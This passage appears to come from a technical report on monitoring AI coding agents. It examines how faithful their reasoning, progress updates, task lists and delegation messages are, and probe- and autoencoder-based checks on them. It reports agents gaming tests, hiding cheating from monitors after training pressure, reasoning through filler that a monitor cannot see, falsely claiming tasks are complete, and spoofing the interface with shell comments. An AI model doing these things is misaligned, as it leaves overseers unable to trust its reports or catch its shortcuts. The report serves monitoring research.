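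Jia and colleagues apply their three conditions, sufficiency, completeness and necessity, to the whole reasoning text rather than to single sentences. Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee meeting the others. For example, reasoning written to justify an answer the model has already chosen can be sufficient without being necessary. Necessity is the only condition that can't be established from transcripts alone.

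To measure completeness, Jia and colleagues mask the prompt, which means that they stop the model from drawing on it directly while it generates the answer. They then compare the probabilities of the possible answers with and without the mask, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With P again the prompt, C the reasoning and A the answer, this is

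D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

Suppose there are only two possible edits to auth.py, a real repair and a change that only makes the login test pass. With the whole context available, the model's probability of making the test-only edit is 90%. If that drops to 30% when the model has only its reasoning, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. Something in the prompt made the test-only edit more likely, and the reasoning did not contain it. If the probability drops only to 88%, the divergence is about 0.002. Masking the reasoning instead of the prompt gives the corresponding measure of necessity.

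Jia and colleagues checked their measures against a hint test. Four judging models found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged its hints 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The masking measure of necessity ranked the two models in the opposite order, and the completeness measure became erratic when a model was almost certain of its answer, which happened after training on code repair. Jia and colleagues therefore prefer gradient-based measures, which record how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each part of the text. These ranked the models in the same order as the hint test but require access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use them on the hosted models in Claude Code or Codex.

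### Computation that leaves no text

These tests all start from reasoning that a model has written. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether models can do useful work without writing any. They told 13 models to answer immediately, and in some runs placed a filler sequence before the answer, such as a list of animals or the digits of pi. The sequence was the same for every problem, so it contained nothing about any particular answer. Many models still scored higher with it, by up to 13 percentage points. When the task was to count the variables in a short piece of code, all 17 kinds of filler helped the open-weight model Qwen3-235B.

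In another experiment, filler let Claude Opus 4.5 satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on its main task. A monitor reading only the text would have found no sign of that condition.

The tasks were small and artificial, and Baherwani and colleagues do not claim that a model could use filler to deceive a monitor in a realistic setting. The gain was also well below what ordinary written reasoning provides, and it depended on the type of filler and the model. The animal list that helped one model could harm another. Extra computation may not fully explain the gain, because filler also changes the position of everything after it. Still, the experiments show that a consideration's absence from the text is weak evidence that it played no part in the answer, at least when the consideration is simple.

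### Are the hints too easy?

The main objection to hint tests is that they use hints a model can understand without writing anything down, such as a statement that a professor recommends option A. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) develops this objection and tests it. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, regards written reasoning as a scratchpad that is most informative when the model could not have done the work without it.

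METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, so that guessing was very unlikely to succeed. It kept only problems the model had failed in all ten attempts. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, a record of changes to a program gives the answer as 4,002 plus the length of a Latin phrase. In another, two colleagues discuss a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta, and the answer is the puzzle's solution plus 4.

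For each clue, METR estimated the probability that the model would find the clue's answer without writing any reasoning. The three clues it had copied from Anthropic's test were trivial by this measure for every model. METR also examined 21,272 attempts by Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B at clues that required written reasoning. It found only three in which the reasoning plausibly hid both the clue and the steps used to work it out.

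That result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Reasoning counts as faithful if it either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step in solving it. In one of METR's invented examples, a model claims to have dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and later adds 7. The dream story is false, but the text passes because it shows all the arithmetic. Under the strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues.

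METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the reasoning and final answer, but not the clue, and asked it whether the solver had used one. o3 detected 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue, and about 99% even where the clue was trivial and the reasoning often unfaithful. Reasoning can therefore misrepresent what drove an answer and still contain enough evidence for another model to detect that a clue was used.

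By default, the models ignored many of the clues, so METR used a rather unnatural prompt to make them cooperate, which may also have made them more open about the clues. METR and a partner company then spent many hours trying to provoke concealment, and the results held up against modest attempts. The detector correctly cleared 96.2% of honest attempts, but false alarms would still outnumber real cases if the behaviour were rare. If ten sessions in 10,000 involved it, the detector would catch nearly all ten and also flag about 380 innocent ones.

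OpenAI obtained similar results in coding. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an older model, to monitor an advanced agent during training. The agent had learned to avoid its tests by exiting the program before all of them had run or by raising an error that made the system skip them. The monitor caught 60% of these cases when given only the agent's actions and outputs, and 95% when also given its reasoning. In one case, the agent wrote in its reasoning that a genuine solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" a checking function to always return true.

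Baker and colleagues argue that monitorability is the more useful property to measure. Researchers can label an action as cheating or honest and count how often a monitor is right, but they can't label a model's true reasoning process. Baker and colleagues call reasoning faithful with respect to a given property of the output if it contains all the information needed to predict that property. For example, reasoning that never explains why the code uses certain variable names may still be faithful with respect to cheating.

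Monitoring could stop working if models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning on purpose. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports how well 13 models followed instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. The tests used more than 13,000 tasks, including real software repairs. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. Telling a model it was being monitored raised control slightly.

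OpenAI acknowledges that a model's ability to follow an instruction about lowercase letters is only a distant proxy for its ability to conceal a plan. The reassuring result also doesn't hold for every company's models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control over its reasoning, and that this went unnoticed at its release because the test did not yet exist. Cheng adds that even weaker Gemini models control their reasoning better than OpenAI's models do.

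### What training does to the text

Baker and colleagues tried penalising reasoning that revealed cheating. They used a less advanced agent that had to make failing tests pass. It was instructed not to change the tests but could still do so. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed after they undid the agent's changes to the tests.

In ordinary training, the agent cheated more and more often, and its written reasoning openly described the cheating. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only this reasoning caught nearly every case. Baker and colleagues then changed the reward so that the agent also had to avoid triggering the monitor. With the new reward, the agent produced more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated often, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical case, the reasoning listed a few sensible approaches and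 some files to examine, and then the agent rewrote a test so that it would pass.

Early in training, the penalty brought only benefits. Later, the agent cheated without triggering warnings, and Baker and colleagues could detect this only because they had an independent measure of cheating. Without one, a company would have seen the warnings stop and might have concluded that the cheating had stopped too.

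Google later measured a similar effect in one of its own training runs, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while solution features typical of shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of the model's shortcuts that its reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

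The 61% fall is in shortcut-related vocabulary, and without other figures it would look like progress. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as their typical features did, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (0.364 × 1.26 ÷ 0.112 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent, which Google treats as evidence that the pressure caused the decline. The effect was weaker than in OpenAI's experiment, where the monitor missed almost all of the cheating.

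Less direct pressures may have similar effects. Baker and colleagues suggest that if users see reasoning summaries and then choose between two responses, their choices reward reasoning whose summaries look appealing. A penalty for length could also train a model to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Nobody has measured how strong these effects are in commercial coding tools.

The evidence is mixed on how ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only the result, affects faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty found the highest step necessity in models trained this way, but they cite Han and colleagues (2026), who found that such training reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. The two studies used different measures and models.

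Jia and colleagues keep the reward unchanged but change what the model learns from it. In one of their tasks, the model repaired faulty code and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. A model can earn that reward by writing a table of the expected outputs while its reasoning describes a careful search for the bug. One of their methods prevents the update after each attempt from strengthening the direct connection from prompt to answer, so the model learns mainly through its reasoning. They report that this made shortcuts more visible in the written reasoning. Their models had at most 12 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the method works at the scale of a commercial coding model.

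### From exam questions to coding sessions

Baker and colleagues used their monitor on real coding tasks, so their results apply most directly to coding agents. METR's argument also gives some reason for optimism, because a complicated plan to sabotage a program would probably need written reasoning. But skipping a test would not, and many of the shortcuts that matter in coding are similarly simple, closer to the professor's hint than to the donkey puzzle.

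The tests need adapting because an agent's reasoning is long and alternates with the results of its tool calls. Completeness is the clearest example. In the login task, most of the text that the agent writes to auth.py comes from the old file, which it read earlier and never repeated in its reasoning. The reasoning alone can't predict those lines, so I(P; A | C) is large even if the agent has explained its change perfectly. It makes more sense to choose one property, as Baker and colleagues do, and test whether the reasoning predicts it. For auth.py, the property could be whether the edit repairs the login or only satisfies the test.

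Removing sentences also becomes less informative. If a researcher deletes the statement that the retry code reuses the old token, the model can work that out again from the code, which is still in the conversation. If it then makes the same edit, that is only weak evidence that the original sentence didn't matter.

A researcher could still do a hint test by running the login task 100 times with an old comment in auth.py that attributes the problem to the retry code, and 100 times without it. There are no fixed options to count, so someone would have to sort the edits into types. Suppose the agent changes the retry code in 60 sessions with the comment and 35 without it. The comment then accounts for about 25 of the 60, though there is no way to tell which 25. If the reasoning cites the comment in 15 of the 60, the raw score is 15/60, or 25%. If the comment influenced all 15, the corrected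 score is 15/25, or 60%. The correction is usually small for exam questions, but here it more than doubles the score.

An agent might also acknowledge the comment when it first opens the file but not change the code until thirty tool calls later. Young's panel saw at most 4,000 characters of each reasoning text, which would cover only a small part of such a session. A judge of coding sessions would need the whole record and would have to decide whether an early remark still explains a late decision.

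A developer using a hosted model can plant a comment and check whether the reasoning summaries mention it. If they don't, the model may have left the comment out of its reasoning, or the summariser may have dropped it.

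## Checking written reasoning against the model's internal activity

A language model converts the text it reads into long lists of numbers, which its layers transform in turn to determine the next token. These numbers, called activations, are the intermediate results of the model's computation. They therefore allow a more direct check on written reasoning than a hint test, in which researchers see only the model's inputs and outputs and must infer what caused an answer.

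Such checks are becoming more important because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns the probability of some property. To build one for the login task, a researcher would run the agent many times, save the activations from one layer just before each edit, and label each edit as a real repair or a change that only makes the test pass. Training then finds a weight for each number in the list. If h is the list of activations, w the weights and b a constant, the simplest probe computes

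p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model itself does not change, and the calculation is so small that a probe can score every step while the agent works.

Probes typically fail by learning to detect something correlated with the property instead of the property itself. For example, if most of the test-only edits in the training data came from sessions with long files, the probe may learn to detect long files. It would still score well on new examples from the same collection.

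In reward hacking, a model earns its reward by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and probes that detect it in real time. Such a signal can help catch cheating whatever its role in the model. The title's stronger claim, that models know what they are doing, needs other evidence.

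Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present in the activations. Once the agent has read auth.py, its activations probably represent the old comment that blames the retry code, but detecting the comment doesn't show that it caused the edit. To test whether it did, researchers change the activations along the direction the probe found, which is called steering, and see whether the model behaves differently.

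In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe of a model's internal activity to predict whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had generated any reasoning tokens. Steering that activity along the probe's direction reversed the decision in between 7% and 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. When the decision changed, the reasoning often justified the new choice instead of resisting it.

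The signal therefore affected the model's decision, at least in the settings where steering often worked. The low figures are harder to interpret, because the steering may have been too weak or the model may have also relied on other information. The finding about justification is more troubling for developers, because a paragraph explaining why the agent should edit auth.py can look like the deliberation that led to the edit even if the model had largely settled on it beforehand.

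### Answers that come before the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how early a model settles on an answer and how early its text shows it. They gave multiple-choice questions to two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and tried to predict the final answer from successively longer portions of the reasoning. They made the prediction in three ways:

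- A probe used the activations up to that point.
- The model itself had to answer immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and named the answer the model had committed to, or reported that there was none yet.

A probe applied to one token at a time did little better than chance. The probe worked when it combined activations across tokens and learned which tokens to weight more heavily.

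The results depended on the difficulty of the questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the monitor gained accuracy during the reasoning, with a difference of 0 meaning that they improved at the same rate. The difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for gpt-oss-120b.

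They call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but continues to write as if it were not. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe gave one option a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. On a question about Python, the text and the probe's reading changed together when the model identified a difference between two versions of the language.

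Reversals and sudden realisations in the text usually indicated real uncertainty. They occurred 0.020 times per step in responses where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, compared with 0.045 in other responses. Their timing was less informative, because the relationship between reversals in the text and shifts in the probe differed between models and question sets.

Much of the later text was also unnecessary for getting the right answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence preserved 97% of its performance on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. But early confidence is not necessarily a final decision, because the model might still be checking a good first guess. The monitor detected only commitment to an answer, so careful checking before that commitment would also count as performative.

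A coding agent probably does both kinds of reasoning. Reading several files to work out why a login fails after an hour resembles answering the science questions, while choosing a familiar fix for an expired token is closer to recall. An edit is also much harder to probe for than one of four answer options.

### Tracing the features behind an output

Researchers use a probe to look for a property they have chosen in advance. In tracing, they instead start from an output and work back through the features that produced it. A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6.

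An attribution graph is a diagram of how features inside a model contributed to its response to one prompt, usually to a single token of that response. To make one, researchers replace parts of the network with a substitute trained to express activations as features. They then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and draw the strongest connections. To check the graph, they suppress some of the features in the original model and see whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

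The best-known examples come from research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in March 2025 in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's online collection of interpretability research. When the model added 36 and 59, some features estimated the size of the sum while others worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In another case, the user asked for help with a difficult calculation and suggested an answer. The model's written steps appeared to confirm that answer, but the trace showed that the model had worked backwards from it to find a number that fitted.

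In the addition case, the model gave its explanation afterwards, so the explanation is closer to a work report than to raw reasoning. In the second case, the written steps themselves did not match the model's computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku is now several generations old, and two traces are too few to estimate how often such mismatches occur. But the traces showed that researchers could find mismatches without relying on the model's own account.

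Tracing tends to fail by leaving things out. The substitute only approximates the network, and a graph small enough to read omits many weak connections. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that trained researchers have to interpret the results. Boppana and colleagues point out that such methods scale poorly to very long contexts, a serious drawback for a coding session with dozens of files and test results. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain whole networks this way. According to Lindsey, it now gives more priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

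### Translating activations into sentences

Some newer tools give explanations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model, the oracle, trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers collect activations from the model they are studying and put them in the oracle's prompt beside a question, replacing marker tokens. For the login task, the question might be whether the agent expects the fix to last. The oracle is trained on questions with known answers, such as which words came just before or after the point where the activations were collected.

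A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, needs no questions or labelled answers. It uses two further copies of the model. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a piece of text, and the other, the reconstructor, uses only that text to produce an estimate ĥ of the original activation:

h → text → ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, so the text has to contain enough information for the reconstructor to recover the activation. In practice, the text also becomes more informative to human readers during training.

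Anthropic has used NLAs to look for thoughts that Claude does not write down. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the NLA explanations showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested 16% of the time, although it never wrote this. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair problems, and below 1% in conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the explanations referred to ways of avoiding detection.

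In another experiment, Anthropic trained a small Claude model to have a hidden motivation and asked an automated auditor to find it. The auditor failed in most attempts, but it succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

The explanations can also be false. One included the false statement that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anyone with the text can catch that mistake, but a false statement about the model's reasons is much harder to detect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that false claims about the input did not become rarer as NLA training continued.

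This is partly because the training method does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. In an extreme case, the verbaliser might always write "the user is in a hurry" when the agent is about to skip a test. The reconstructor could learn the association and recover the activation, but a developer would learn nothing about the test. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) attributes this problem to the training objective, regardless of model size.

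An explanation may also come partly from the verbaliser, the capable language model that translates activations into text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found explanations that drew on the verbaliser's own processing instead of the monitored model's. If the verbaliser can infer from an activation that an agent is repairing a login, it can produce a plausible account of what such an agent might be thinking.

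Activation oracles have related problems. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned oracle can have blind spots for particular concepts, so its failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the model was not representing it. Oracles also give no measure of confidence in their answers. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways to add one, using models that had learned a secret word but never revealed it. The most reliable method was to have the oracle score a list of possible answers prepared in advance, which works only when the auditor already has some idea of what to look for.

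Other researchers are trying to make the translations easier to check. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the source text from an activation, which a person can inspect, and then have a separate model answer questions about it. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trains a model to write example texts that strongly activate a chosen direction in the network. Running those texts through the original model shows whether they do, but someone still has to decide what they have in common. Neither method shows that the information it recovers influenced what the model did.

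Translation tools are already in use despite these problems. Lindsey reports that they are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that the company does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In May 2026, Anthropic said it looked for recurring themes in the explanations instead of trusting single claims, and confirmed important findings by other methods. An NLA also generated hundreds of tokens for every activation, which made it impractical to explain each token of a long session.

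### Detecting false claims of completion

The study closest to coding tools concerns the work report. In October 2026, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, used probes to detect when an agent was likely to claim success on a task it had not completed. They make two yes-or-no judgements about each episode, meaning one attempt at a task. The first is whether the record of execution shows that the agent completed the task as requested, and the second is whether the final report claims or strongly implies that it did. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, an episode is unfaithful when

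φ_exec < φ_report

Under this definition, an agent is faithful if it fails and admits the failure, or if it uses a substitute source and mentions the substitution. An agent can also count as unfaithful without intending to deceive.

Xu and colleagues collected 3,210 episodes from Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B-it. Some tasks were impossible because the file reader was broken, the file was irrelevant or the document did not exist. In others, everything worked. The agents were told not to give up, told to report limitations honestly, or given neither instruction. People judged the final reports on the impossible tasks. The collection contained 940 unfaithful episodes, 839 honest reports of failure and 1,431 genuine successes.

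At each step, the system saves the activations for the last token of the input, before the model writes anything. The probe combines the activations from the first step, a weighted average of those from the most recent two or three steps, and those from just before the final report. It then returns a risk between 0 and 1. At the final step, the probe predicts a false report using only activations from before the report, without comparing the report with the record.

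The main measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful episode receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen faithful one. The probe's AUC was between 0.91 and 0.93 for the three models. DeepSeek-V3.2, judging the complete record as text, scored between 0.81 and 0.84. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled episodes from the same collection. Once the activations were available, the probe took less than 0.2 milliseconds, while a text judge took one to three seconds.

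When the risk exceeds 0.5 during a task, the system interrupts the agent and tells it to check whether it really obtained the evidence it needs. A similar check before the final answer tells it to withdraw unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues tested this on impossible tasks, with these rates of unfaithful reports:

| Model | Instruction | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B-it | Don't give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
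| Gemma3-12B-it | Neither | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B-it | Report honestly | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Don't give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Report honestly | 33.1% | 9.8% |

The average fell by 40.6 percentage points, from about 57% to 16%. Instructing the agents to be honest achieved part of this reduction without access to activations, but correction lowered the rate further. Corrected runs were also shorter on average, because agents often gave up on an impossible task and reported the failure.

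In one episode, an agent had to download and summarise the proceedings of a 2033 physics conference, which it could not obtain. It prepared to report that it had saved a summary. After two rounds of final correction, it admitted that it had not obtained the document or created a summary. The risk score was still 0.77, so the system would have continued if it had not reached its limit. A high score therefore does not mean the text shown to the user is false.

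The probe may succeed partly by recognising difficult tasks. The impossible and solvable tasks belonged to different groups, and for Qwen3-8B the risk was already high early in unfaithful episodes. Removing the activations from the first step, before the agent had tried anything, reduced the probe's F1 score for that model from 0.80 to 0.69. (F1 combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of unfaithful episodes caught.) Xu and colleagues suggest that those activations represent what the task requires, but the activations may also reveal what kind of task it is.

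The probes transferred unevenly to new kinds of work. When the researchers left web research out of the training data, the probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUC of 0.498 on web research tasks, no better than chance. Adding four labelled examples of each type of outcome under each instruction raised this to 0.842. None of the tasks involved repairing software, so a team could not assume that the same probe would detect a false claim that a login fix had been tested past the hour.

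The published accuracy figures for Qwen3-14B imply that the probe wrongly flagged roughly one in seven faithful episodes. If 20 of 1,000 reports were false, it would catch about 17 of them and also flag around 140 accurate ones. The correction test used only impossible tasks, so it does not show how often the system would lead an agent to withdraw a true claim of success.

### Who can run these checks

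All of these methods require a model's activations, which only the provider has when the model is hosted. Xu and colleagues note that their system could work with hosted models only if the provider supplied comparable internal data.

A team that runs gpt-oss on its own machines could train a probe on its coding sessions. Anthropic has also released trained NLAs for several open models. The results would apply only to the model the team studied, because a probe trained on one model's activations needs retraining for another.

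Users of hosted tools still have only hint tests and the action log. A provider could run a probe and return its risk score with each tool call or final report, without revealing the raw reasoning. Developers would have to rely on the provider's probe, but they could check its warnings against their own action logs.

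## Progress updates, task lists and messages between agents

A developer watching a coding agent sees mostly short status text: an indicator that the model is busy, a note about the next step, a line for each action or group of actions, and often a task list with some items ticked. The harness generates some of this text from events it has recorded, and the model writes the rest. The two kinds of text can look much the same on screen, but the harness can verify very little of what the model writes.

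| Display | Who writes the words | What the harness can vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Activity indicator | The harness | A request is still open |
| Progress update | The model, in a shortened version | Its place in the session |
| Action line | The harness | The model made these tool calls |
| Task list | The model | The model set each item's status |
| Instruction to another agent | The model that delegates the work | A message went to that agent |

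Even the activity indicator can mislead, because a request can stay open while no work is being done. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, the release notes for Claude Code, subagents (additional agents that take on part of a task) could hang silently until April 2026 if they stalled partway through a response. Claude Code now reports an error after ten minutes.

### Notes for the person watching

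Several recent Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, can write progress updates between tool calls. Anthropic describes an update as a note on what the model has just found and is about to do, written for the person watching rather than as reasoning. Each update appears in its own block directly before the tool call it introduces. The model can write one update per call or skip it.

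The update in the login task contains two claims that need different checks. The first, "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token", describes work already done. The action log shows that the agent read auth.py, so the developer can check the claim by opening the file. But "confirmed" might suggest that the agent also reproduced the failure, which it did not. The second claim, that the agent is editing auth.py, describes a call that has not run yet. If the developer refuses the edit, this claim may stay on the screen even though the file never changed.

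The developer also reads only a summary of the note, normally a sentence or two. As with reasoning, the model gets the full text back when the harness returns the block, so the agent continues from text that the model wrote for the developer but the developer has not seen.

The default setting, "omitted", hides updates as well as reasoning. Under "summarized", the harness receives both in the same type of block, with no label to distinguish them. For example, two blocks might arrive before the edit, one considering whether the clock is drifting and the other announcing the token fix. A harness that prints both presents a passing thought and a statement meant for the user as the same kind of text. It can't assume that the last block before the call is the update, because the model may have skipped the update and written only reasoning.

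The "updates" setting, still in beta, solves this because only progress updates contain text under it, so the harness can show any block with text as a status line. The text summarises a note, with one exception. If a response reaches its length limit soon after a tool call, the last block may contain the fixed sentence "This part of the response was interrupted before it finished."

The number of progress updates does not reliably show whether an agent reasoned before acting or how much work it is doing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that turns off reasoning at the start of a response but still returns progress updates. According to Anthropic, these models write fewer updates at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls, so a developer who raises the effort for a difficult bug and leaves the agent running may get the least commentary on the work that most needs it. Anthropic advises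 developers whose interfaces depend on updates to ask for them in the prompt.

Updates are easy to test because each one is next to the tool call it introduces. A program can pair them and check whether the file and action in the update match those in the call. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls, 40 of them have an update, and 38 of those updates match. The updates are then 95% accurate (38/40) but cover only 20% of the calls (40/200). Anthropic's documentation gives no figure for accuracy or coverage.

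### Lines that stand for several actions

Coding tools often combine similar tool calls into a line such as "Read 3 files". A harness can produce this line by counting calls of the same type, without asking the model to describe them, so the count is more reliable than a progress update. But it leaves out the file names, so a reader following the login task couldn't tell whether the agent had looked at the server's clock settings. The count also doesn't show how much of each file the agent read. If the agent printed a fourth file with a shell command, the harness might list that as a command instead of a file read.

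Developers can usually see the details with one keystroke. In Claude Code, Ctrl+O switches between the normal and verbose transcripts, and they can also open the transcript in a text editor. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, describes Codex's trace as visible but summarised, with an optional "transcript mode".

Shortening can also lead developers to mistake the model's words for the harness's. In a shell command, a line that begins with # is a comment, which the computer ignores. A model could write "# run the login test" on the first line of a command and delete the test on the next. If the harness displays only the first line, the developer sees the model's harmless description where they expect the command itself. In April 2026, Claude Code began showing such commands in full in its transcript. Anthropic described the change as closing a "UI-spoofing vector",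 meaning a way to make the interface show something false. The release note does not mention any case of a model doing this.

Claude Code also has a focus view, which shows only the agent's final message. According to Anthropic's notes for April, Claude writes more self-contained summaries in this view because the user will see nothing else. The developer therefore gets a fuller final message but depends on it entirely unless they open the transcript.

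The transcript itself can have gaps. Before another fix that month, Claude Code did not log the failure when it couldn't save part of a transcript, for example because the disk was full. The agent may therefore have taken actions that are missing from an older transcript.

### What a tick records

On longer tasks, an agent often displays a list of steps and ticks them off. The model writes the steps in a tool call and marks them as done in later calls, and the harness redraws the list each time. A tick records the model's claim that a step is done, which the harness does not verify unless someone has added a check.

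Suppose the agent has ticked all four items on its list for the login task. The action log contains the following:

| Ticked item | Actions in the log | What they support |
|---|---|---|
| Find out why the login test fails | The agent read auth.py | The agent looked at the relevant code, but its diagnosis may be wrong |
| Renew the token in the retry code | The agent wrote auth.py, with a new refresh call | The agent made the change |
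| Run all the tests | The agent ran the login test, which passed | The agent ran one test |
| Check a login that is more than an hour old | None | Nothing |

Of the items ticked on the list, the log fully supports only the change to the retry code. The ticks for the full tests and the hour-old login overstate what the agent did, so they also fit Xu and colleagues' definition of an unfaithful final report. The agent may simply have treated the login test as the only one that mattered.

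The model ticks off an item with a tool call, so the tick also appears in the action log. Someone who searches the log for completed items will find all four, each with a timestamp. Those entries prove only that the model marked the items as done. To check that the work was done, a reviewer has to look instead for the file writes, commands and results that each item required.

The model can also change the list. If it replaces "Run all the tests" with "Run the login test" before ticking the item, the tick is accurate, but the agent has dropped most of the testing. The screen may show only the latest wording, while the log contains both. Agents sometimes abandon stated plans, so a developer who relies on a list should compare its first version with its last.

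A harness could make some ticks more reliable by linking them to evidence. For example, it could mark "Run all the tests" as done only after the full test command had finished without an error. This would not work for "Find out why the login test fails", because no command can confirm a diagnosis. Requiring the tests to pass would also give the agent a reason to weaken them.

### Instructions from one agent to another

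When an agent delegates work, the developer has more texts to compare. OpenAI's guide for programmers says that a root agent can create subagents, each with its own task and its own record of the conversation. By default, up to three subagents can work at once. Subagents can also create their own subagents, with no fixed limit on the number of levels. The root agent uses the spawn_agent action to assign a task, send_message to pass on information, and followup_task to assign more work. It then combines the results into a single answer.

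Codex follows the same pattern. When many agents are running, it waits for all the results it requested, then returns what OpenAI calls a consolidated response. The developer therefore reads the root agent's account of what the subagents reported about their work. In one of OpenAI's sample programs, three agents review a code change for correctness, security and missing tests, and the program keeps only the root agent's final answer. The API labels each piece of output with the agent that produced it, so a program can also show the other agents' output, as another OpenAI sample does.

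The instructions to subagents matter most when something goes wrong. Suppose a developer asks for a login fix that doesn't change how long tokens last. The root agent tells a subagent to make logins last longer than an hour, and the subagent extends the token's lifetime to thirty days. The changed line shows the new lifetime, but only the instruction shows that the root agent left out the restriction. A developer who couldn't see the instruction might wrongly conclude that the subagent had ignored the restriction.

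In summer 2026, many Codex users lost access to these instructions. As ignatremizov reported in *Regression*, an issue on Codex's public tracker, OpenAI merged a change on 5 June that encrypted the messages in MultiAgentV2, Codex's new system for delegation. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (2026) reports that the saved session's record of each delegation contains an encrypted message and an empty field where the readable text used to be. Only OpenAI's servers can decrypt the message, which they do when the subagent's model processes it.

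The change was released in version 0.138.0 on 8 June, but it became much harder to avoid in July, when MultiAgentV2 became the default for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. According to Hyrax, MultiAgentV2 is selected by information supplied with Sol, so a developer cannot avoid it by leaving the feature out of the project's settings. In the same weeks, Codex was showing empty placeholders instead of reasoning summaries.

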